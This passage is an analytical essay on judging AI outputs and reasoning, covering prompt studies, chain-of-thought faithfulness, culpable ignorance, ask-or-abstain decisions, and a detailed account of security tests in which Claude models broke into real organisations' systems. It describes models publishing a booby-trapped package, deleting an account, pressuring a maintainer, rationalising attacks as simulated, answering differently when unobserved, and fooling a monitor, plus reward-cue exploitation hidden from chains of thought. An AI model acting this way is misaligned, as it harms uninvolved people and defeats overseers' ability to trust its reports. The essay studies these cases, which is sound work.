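In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same four-step instruction. The model was right in all 100 runs with a ten-line prompt. It was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another when the instruction was inside the prompt of more than 60 lines that Jo's interview-coaching product uses. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. One output began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. The follow-up did not test the newer model without the four steps, so they may not have contributed to the improvement from 85% to 100%.

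Both of Jo's studies used a single question, to which the answer was always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts on four models using their pairs, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved the paired score, by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its performance when the requirement applied, but made it choose the demanding option more often when the requirement did not apply. Jo's four steps may do better, but testing this would take a question where the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

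### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A model can even write down the decisive consideration and then give an answer that conflicts with it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes numbers, which can lead the model to calculate something instead of questioning the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the impossible plan in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. The researchers had selected requests that made a strong model fail, so these rates do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

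In many of the failures, the model noticed the problem and helped anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising the trap. That figure leaves out the cases in which it recognised the trap and refused. With those refusals included, their numbers give a rate of about 56%, which is still high.

For four of the models, Wu and colleagues then took the cases where the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the task. In more than 90% of the new answers, the models identified the impossibility. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense they need but that the numbers suppress it, which would make this a failure of performance rather than competence. That is plausible for these cases, but in all of them the model had already mentioned the problem. The experiment does not show that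 a model knew better when it had noticed nothing.

### Was the question unclear?

Some people blamed the car-wash question itself. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, which sells AI models, sees the challenge as a test of whether a model can tell what a user intends. She says people should not be surprised when a model misses the point of a deliberately murky question.

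The question doesn't rule out that the car is already at the car wash, or that the user is going there to buy sponges. But the philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect speakers to mention anything unusual that matters, and the essay *The Car Wash Test* applies his observation to this question. Since the user mentions nothing unusual, we should assume that her car is with her, that it runs, and that she wants to wash it at the nearby car wash.

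The defence also fails to explain what the models did. A model that found the question ambiguous should do much better once the prompt resolves the ambiguity, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still wrong in 14 of 20 runs when its prompt said where the car was. The reasons the models gave were about fuel and exercise, not the possibility that the car might already be at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 did suggest walking there and then driving the car through, but it didn't say how the car would have got there.

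### How newer models do

Models released since February 2026 do better on the question, but not reliably. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) ran it 51 times on May 3 in the apps ordinary subscribers use. Claude Opus 4.7 passed when it could adjust how long it thought. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both times. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes. These results are only a rough guide because Horrocks tried each setting once. His wording, "My car is dirty", also leaves the reader to infer that the user wants to wash the car.

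With thinking off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. Four different models would rarely sample identical text, so the app may have used one model, or one stored answer, for all four. If so, an assessor should criticise the app rather than the models.

A correct answer is now weaker evidence of reasoning than it was in February. Danilevsky told IBM that nobody can use the example any more, because models have learned it from the internet. Horrocks's results suggest that many models still hadn't learned it by May, but a model trained on the discussion can answer "drive" from memory. Changing the errand to buying a gift card exposes memorisation, because "drive" is then the wrong answer.

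### Are stated reasons operative?

A model's chain of thought can omit what led to its answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that a certain answer was correct, or the answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had usually made the difference, so they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

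Claude's chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, and often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could use a planted cue to earn rewards for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the cue in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

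Using a hint can be rational, since a user's opinion is evidence. The problem is that the stated reasons omit the hint, so a reader who checks them is evaluating the wrong argument. People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had affected them.

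Models may also lack access to the process that produced their answer. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one process that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model gave the standard school method of carrying the one.

The hint experiments may make chains of thought look less informative than they are. Following a hint takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model needs the text as working space and has difficulty hiding what its answer depends on. A stated reason is therefore better evidence for a long calculation than for a question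 the model could have answered at once.

A model produces tokens one after another, so nothing it writes after its answer can have influenced that answer. The correct explanation that followed "Short answer: Walk." therefore played no part in producing the answer, and neither does any justification that a user asks for afterwards. Text before the answer can influence it but may not. Horrocks describes a run from April 2026 in which DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in its chain of thought, then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk".

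An assessor can apply the counterfactual test to the chain of thought to find out whether a stated reason affected the output. In Jo's first study, every correct answer under the four-step prompt followed a task statement about the car, but something earlier could have produced both the statement and the answer. The assessor would have to replace "get the car to the car wash" with "get to the car wash", let the model continue from there many times, and count how often the answer was still "drive".

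In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues point out that such edits can have small and unstable effects when they insert a sentence the model would not have written itself. They prefer to resample the sentence until the model produces a different one. A model may also restate a deleted consideration a few lines later, which makes the deletion seem to have little effect, so they keep resampling until the consideration stays out. When they applied this method to models that blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the blackmail followed. Someone reading a single chain of thought could easily have taken those sentences for the motive.

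## When a false belief excuses an AI system's action

A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. She had every reason to trust the label, so her false belief excuses her. It would not excuse her if she had never looked at the label, or if she had noticed that the liquid was the wrong colour but, not wanting to be late by fetching another vial, told herself that the manufacturer must have changed the dye. She sincerely believes in all three cases that she is giving the right drug, so whether the belief excuses her depends on how she came to hold it.

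The same question arises when an AI system does harm while holding a false belief. It is harder to answer there because a consideration in the chain of thought may have had little effect on the action, as the blackmail experiments showed. Whether or not anyone can blame the system, its developer can use the answer to decide what to repair. The fault lies in what people told the system if it had good grounds for its belief, but if it had none, better information may not prevent the next accident.

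### Culpable ignorance

Martha Tolson's husband deserted her in 1881. She heard that he had drowned on the way to America, and after more than five years she remarried. He then came back. In *R v Tolson* (1889), English judges quashed her conviction for bigamy because she had believed on reasonable grounds that he was dead. The standard for self-defence is lower. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a man had punched a stranger who seemed to be assaulting a youth but was detaining a thief. The Court of Appeal held that an honest mistake was enough, even an unreasonable one. It added that if a belief is unreasonable, the defendant may never have really held it.

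Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), uses the term "benighting act" for the earlier failure that leaves a person ignorant. The nurse's benighting act was failing to read the label. Philosophers disagree about whether she is then to blame for the injection or only for not reading. Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), is more sceptical about blame. He argues that if the nurse did not realise that skipping the label was wrong, she was ignorant then too, and we have to look for a still earlier fault. We can stop looking only when we find a moment when she knew she was acting wrongly and did it anyway, and such moments are hard to find. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that we can fairly blame people for ignorance that comes from arrogance or complacency, even if they never noticed it.

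With an AI system, the assessor at least has a transcript to search for such a moment.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

W. K. Clifford described the convenient kind of false belief in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship needs an expensive overhaul. He reminds himself how many voyages it has survived and dismisses his doubts about the builders as ungenerous. Sincerely believing that the ship is safe, he sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

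Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people cannot simply believe what they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable to them. They search for one and stop when they find it. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), people tested their saliva with a strip that was actually ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who thought no change meant a health problem took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than those who thought it meant good health.

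A model can show the same pattern without wanting anything. We can call its reasoning biased if how it interprets evidence depends on whether the interpretation lets it continue its task. An assessor can test for bias in this sense by keeping the evidence the same and changing everything else.

### Four security tests

Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. It identified a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then turned up no others as serious.

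All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did. It set no limits on where they could look.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in PyPI, a public registry of software, where it reached 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's database.
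- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, in four separate runs. In the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- A research model that Anthropic has not released, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into the systems of an unrelated organisation after its own target had shut down.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine in January and read one person's private information.

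### The first verdict and its critics

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, that is, of the models' training to behave well. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and had only worked on the task they were given. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism did not clearly show that it was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised a real company. But the company faulted Mythos 5 for how far the model had gone, whatever it believed.

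Critics objected that Anthropic had inferred the models' beliefs from their chains of thought, and they found those beliefs suspiciously convenient. Mythos 5 had taken the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that someone had staged them. Gemini 3 made the same mistake about the year, but in a less dangerous setting. The critics also rejected the comparison between models, because the research model had faced a different exercise and had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broken into one before it stopped. A fair comparison would have several models continue from the same point in the same transcript. To test the excuse, the critics suggested inserting the opposite belief into the chain of thought and seeing whether the attack continued. In the models' defense, none of them had set out to hack strangers.

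On September 9, Anthropic largely withdrew its verdict. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it now saw two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

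### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had missed. They showed each tool output from the run, without the preceding context, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly did so in its chain of thought in only three cases (1%). It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%.

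Some of this gap exists because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the model could skip during the run. But this cannot explain much of the gap, since when the model did answer the question, it classified fewer than 2% of the outputs as real.

A more serious problem is that the fresh copies had not seen the prompt. A payment page on its own is probably real. In an exercise whose organisers have promised that there is no internet, it is more likely to be an imitation, and a model that considers that promise is using evidence. The experiment therefore rules out the excuse that Mythos 5 could not recognise the signs, but it does not show whether the model was biased or reasonably trusted the prompt. To test that, the fresh copies would need to see the prompt and the outputs without the model's own actions and reasoning.

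We can estimate how far the model could reasonably trust the prompt. Suppose the prompt made the odds 99 to 1 that everything the model could reach was simulated, and that each output was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such output, the odds are still about 25 to 1 in favour of a simulation, so the model is right to call the output simulated. After four independent outputs, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 in favour of a real system. The signs in the actual case were not fully independent, since a designer who had imitated one website well would probably have imitated others. But a model that goes back to 99 to 1 at each new sign can dismiss every one of them, even though together they outweigh the prompt.

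The transcript contains something close to a benighting act. At action 81 of nearly 1,900, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the registry's defences against automated sign-ups seemed like the real internet. At action 82, it considered whether this was a simulation, wrote that publishing the package in the real registry would be a real attack and not okay, and then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The model had recognised that whether its action was an attack depended on whether the internet was real. It never systematically tested this, although it had well over a thousand actions left before it published anything.

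### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation excused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic tested this by resampling from action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that the systems were real and let the model continue many times. The share of replays in which it remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45%.

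The model changed its behavior only when the evidence was conclusive. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The belief was therefore not a mere pretext, since the model gave up its original plan when the evidence flatly contradicted the belief. But the model could go on without believing in the simulation, as long as it lacked proof that the internet was real.

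That is a good reason to use the word "recklessness". Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should have been aware of the risk but was not. In one replay from action 81, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the 5 was "a lazy hedge" and the true figure was 1% to 2% or less.

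Mythos 5 fails even the belief-relative standard, the most lenient of the three, unless it was practically certain that it was in a simulation. Suppose that finding the flag is worth 1 in a simulation, and that the same action does harm H to strangers if the internet is real. With a 5% chance that it is real, the expected value of going on is 0.95 − 0.05H, which is negative when H is more than 19. With a 1% chance, H has to be more than 99. Spreading hostile software to people who have nothing to do with the test is surely more than 99 times as bad as failing one exercise, so the expected value is negative even at 1%.

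A further experiment suggests that the bias may not have needed a motive, such as the wish to save money that Clifford's shipowner had. The researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context window, 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this momentum. On this account, the model kept going because its context was full of its own earlier steps, and it wrote that it was in a simulation when those steps needed an explanation.

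### Asking the model and reading its activity

The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to the package, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, even though signs of this had kept accumulating. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%.

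When the model did admit some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7% it stopped or scaled down its actions. Answers that change with the audience, or with the consequences of an admission, cannot all be honest reports of one belief. But these answers are weaker evidence about the original run than the replays are, because the wording of a question affected the answer, and a question about harm can prompt a doubt that the model did not have while it was working.

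The last method used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the chain of thought did. Such tools sometimes produce false details, and the 19% is hard to interpret without the rate for passages where the environment really was simulated. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

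The company's researchers say they trust chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. For judging an excuse, the replays deserve more weight because they compare what the model does under different conditions and don't depend on the model being honest or knowing why it acted. Although other models graded most of the outputs in all these experiments, a grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts the difference between two percentages less than it distorts a single percentage.

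A convenient belief can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran an automated monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the claim in the chain of thought that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half. Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll found a milder version of this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). They trained models to have a habit, then instructed them to avoid it. The models wrote plausible justifications for disobeying, and smaller models acting as judges missed some of these and occasionally accepted them. An assessor would do well to look at what a system did before reading why it thought the action was allowed.

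### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7's chain of thought described the website and the users as real, so its action cannot be excused as a case of mistaking the company for a simulation. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company and the exercise shared a name and it could reach the website from the exercise's network.

In this case, the replays show that a different belief affected what the model did, namely that it had permission. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had been in business for years, the model acted against the company about as often as before, in 67% of replays compared with 69%. When they added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read information without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding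 access reduced the figure to zero. The model's belief that it had permission would have been a good excuse if it had been reasonable.

The model's belief that it was authorised was not reasonable. Asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave on average a 47% chance that it was a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it was a real company with no connection to the exercise. A one-in-four chance of having the wrong target was reason to check before acting. When the researchers replayed key moments, the model questioned its authorisation only 1.5% of the time. Yet every time they asked who exactly had granted it, the model conceded that nobody had, which it could have recognised earlier by asking itself the same question.

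### The model that checked

The research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, as Mythos 5 should have done. It used about 50,000 tokens on this after its target shut down. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

During the run, this model read 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet. The gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because the comparison covers only the period when the model was actively asking whether it was in a simulation. In follow-up answers, it always admitted at least some bias. We should excuse this model more than Mythos 5 for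 its belief, since a sincere inquiry can go wrong. Its actions are harder to excuse, because it assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and attacked them, and it is not obvious that a contestant may break into other contestants' machines even in a simulated contest.

In July, the model's stopping had looked like the best news in the report. When the researchers replayed the moment when the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a made-up one, so the recognition did matter. It always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its chain of thought asserting that the situation was real. Anthropic does not know whether each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. If so, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time.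 If not, it might have continued until something else stopped it.

The early version of Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of an unrelated owner in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and never asked whether it had permission. But it did try to end the exercise after recognising that it had accidentally made its own target unreachable. The command failed because Anthropic's software was misconfigured. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it tried to end the exercise eight times in all.

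By the facts, all four attacks were wrong. The other two standards separate them.

| | Belief it stated | Judged by its evidence | Judged by its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Reasonable to begin with, unreasonable well before it published the package | Wrong, unless it was practically certain |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real and taking part | Unreasonable, since a shared name is not permission | Wrong, if it thought there was a one-in-four chance of a mistake |
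| Research model | The internet is a sealed copy | Understandable given mixed results, but too confident | Doubtful, since it thought it was attacking other competitors' targets |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The machine belongs to the exercise | Unreasonable, since it hardly considered anything else | Permitted, going by its answers |

Anthropic also ran the comparison the critics had asked for by having nine models continue from the same points. At the decisive moment in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back, and most of the others did so more than half the time. All of them had the same false prompt and the same evidence, so the prompt alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. The ranking of the models is less certain, because each took a single turn in a transcript that another model had mostly written, and Opus 5 almost never held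 back in the research model's transcript.

### What the false prompt still excuses

Given the prompt, much of what the models did at the start of each run is excusable. The exercise called for an attack, and its organisers had ruled out any contact with the outside world. On that information, the models were right to attack the machine they had been given, and could reasonably assume that the first unfamiliar server was part of the exercise. Their training also supported this conclusion, since many of the environments in which developers train such models are simulations.

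Later in the run, the prompt is a weaker excuse, and for Opus 4.7 it is a very weak one, because the model no longer believed it. Opus 4.7 was misled more by not being told which systems were in scope, and the replays suggest that one sentence telling it would have been enough. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 needed a working way to quit the task. When the researchers gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

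People at both Anthropic and its testing partner were responsible for these gaps. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environment connected. Anthropic admits that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more carefully.

Anthropic's responsibility also goes back to training. It produced two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with no legitimate solution, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. A later version trained on more of these tasks scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The decision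 to leave the tasks out is a better candidate than anything in the transcript for the act that made Mythos 5 prone to convenient beliefs.

The company being at fault does not necessarily excuse the model. Suppose a foreman tells a crane operator that a building due for demolition is empty, but then a light goes on in one of the windows. Even though the foreman should have checked the building, the operator should still stop.

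In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 without the false assurance and with the internet deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes one case, in which the model tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and invented users to pressure its maintainer.

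A false belief can't excuse an action that the system takes just as readily after learning the truth. Infobae reports that when researchers edited the model's notes to warn of harm to real people before the attack began, it attacked in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that AISI's investigation found the model often acknowledged the harm and continued anyway.

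AISI's findings are independent, but they concern this case, not the four earlier ones. The September assessment of those four is Anthropic's account of its own product, although the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check it. METR, an independent research organisation, agreed in September to investigate, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. On November 5, METR published a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

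Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to use sealed environments, try to break them beforehand and monitor the models throughout. A later experiment suggests that clear instructions can also help. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic gave six models routine maintenance work in environments with a deliberate flaw. Mythos 5 misused files or credentials that it found outside the environment in 25.8% of cases, and the four newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Typically, the model was convinced that its task allowed this. When the researchers described the environment's boundaries in the prompt and added six rules, the models left the environment 68% to 96% less often, but Mythos 5 still left it in almost a quarter of cases. The newest models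 also mentioned in 43% to 67% of cases that they might be in a test, so some of their caution may rest on that belief, which was correct this time.

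## How missing context distorts the verdict

Anthropic's models stayed inside their environment more often when the prompt described its boundaries, so anyone judging such a model needs to know whether it had that description. A wrong answer may have been the best the system could give if it lacked a relevant fact. The assessor can also lack context, and a sensible output can look absurd to someone who has not seen the system prompt.

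### Assume, ask or abstain

A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache has made an underspecified request, because the right answer depends on facts she hasn't given. The chatbot can assume she takes no other medicines and say yes, ask what she takes, or say that it can't tell and refer her to a pharmacist. It can also give a conditional answer, such as "yes, unless you take a blood thinner", which avoids a follow-up question but fails if she doesn't know that her tablets are blood thinners.

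Underspecified requests are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues examined 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare models. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the queries incomplete (for example, "What is the best team in the league?") and 76% open-ended, meaning many different detailed answers would be acceptable. Three models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context for a good response.

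Few users would tolerate an AI system that asked a question before every second answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. It also lists asking more questions than a simple task needs as a fault.

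An answer given without a clarifying question rests on assumptions about the user. Malaviya and colleagues used another model to rate how well GPT-4o's default answers would suit different kinds of people. The answers seemed to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed moderately with the model's on age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the income finding is shaky. If the pattern is real, an assumption that is reasonable for most users will be wrong more often for some groups than others.

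### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists have a rule for deciding whether to ask, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. Information is worth what it adds to the expected value of the decision:

VOI = Σ P(s) max_a U(a, s) − max_a Σ P(s) U(a, s)

The value of an answer can depend on a missing fact, such as whether the customer takes a blood thinner. The expected benefit of learning that fact is the expected value of choosing an answer after learning it, minus the expected value of the best answer without it. A system should ask when this benefit is greater than the value lost by asking.

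Suppose that 2% of the people who ask about ibuprofen take a blood thinner. Saying yes is worth 1 if the customer takes none and −200 if she takes one. Sending her to a pharmacist is worth 0.3 either way, because she gets the right advice but has to wait for it. Asking her whether she takes one subtracts 0.05.

| Response | No blood thinner (98%) | Blood thinner (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
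| Assume and say yes | 1 | −200 | −3.02 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Ask, then say yes or send her to a pharmacist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Knowing the missing fact adds about 0.69 in value, far more than asking subtracts. But if only one customer in 10,000 took a blood thinner, saying yes at once would be worth 0.98 and asking first only 0.95. And if the question came by email overnight and waiting for a reply subtracted 0.8, the chatbot should abstain.

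A question is worth less if people answer it incorrectly. If one in ten customers on a blood thinner say they take nothing, the expected value of asking falls from 0.94 to 0.54. If more than about one in six say this, the chatbot should send everyone to the pharmacist, who can check their records. The rule also helps choose between questions. Asking whether the customer prefers tablets or capsules is worth nothing here, because neither reply would change the advice.

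Real systems rarely have such exact figures. But an assessor who criticises a system for failing to ask relies on the same kind of estimates and should be able to state them.

### Do models notice the gap?

A system can apply the rule only if it notices that something is missing and can work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (2025) tested the second ability, using problems that lack one necessary fact. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of school math word problems and 98% of those written as equations, but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. On the planning problems, using a chain of thought instead of answering at once raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%.

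These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The difference between tasks may persist in newer models. A school problem involves few quantities, so the missing one tends to stand out, while in a logic puzzle the solver has to work out which of many unknown facts would determine the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing details, false premises and unknown answers. Using a larger model helped little. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. This is probably because the training rewards correct final answers to problems that have one, so a model gets no reward for saying that a problem has no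 answer. To correct this, developers need a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that never answered anything would get full marks on the unanswerable ones.

Models sometimes detect the gap but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Wu and colleagues found much the same with impossible plans in 2026, so the fault persists in newer models, at least on requests that researchers chose for their difficulty.

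If a model writes in its chain of thought that a fact is missing and then answers as though it had the fact, the answer is unreasonable even given only what the model itself wrote. An internal signal that never affects the text, such as a correct answer that a probe can find but the model never gives, is weaker grounds for criticism.

### The Oxford trial of medical assistants

A trial at the University of Oxford shows how much information can be lost between a user and a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The participants chose a course of action and named the conditions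 they considered relevant. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted.

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and had it do the task alone.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
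| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the people with models at choosing a course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the loss occurred before the models had suggested anything. When talking with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message gave only partial information in 16. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and in the other nine the user never did. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

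Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the model working alone and the model in conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 39% of the time, so users were hardly able to pick out the good suggestions.

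Better questions from the model would mainly address the first of these losses, and perhaps only part of it. The models working alone had instructions to name the relevant conditions, whereas some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Other errors did not come from missing information. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

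### Should the model have asked?

Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. This is a strong reason to expect a model to ask questions too. A person with a headache may not realise that it matters how suddenly the pain began. The models could identify the symptoms that mattered, judging by how often they named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario. Asking about the onset takes seconds, and missing a haemorrhage can be fatal. The model can also start by telling the user to call an ambulance if the pain came on suddenly, and then ask about the rest.

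The case is weaker for minor complaints, where ten questions about a runny nose would take more effort than they are worth. Some users also make the model's job harder, and one participant seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. The participants were imagining symptoms they had read about, so people who are really ill might volunteer more, or might be too worried to describe their symptoms well.

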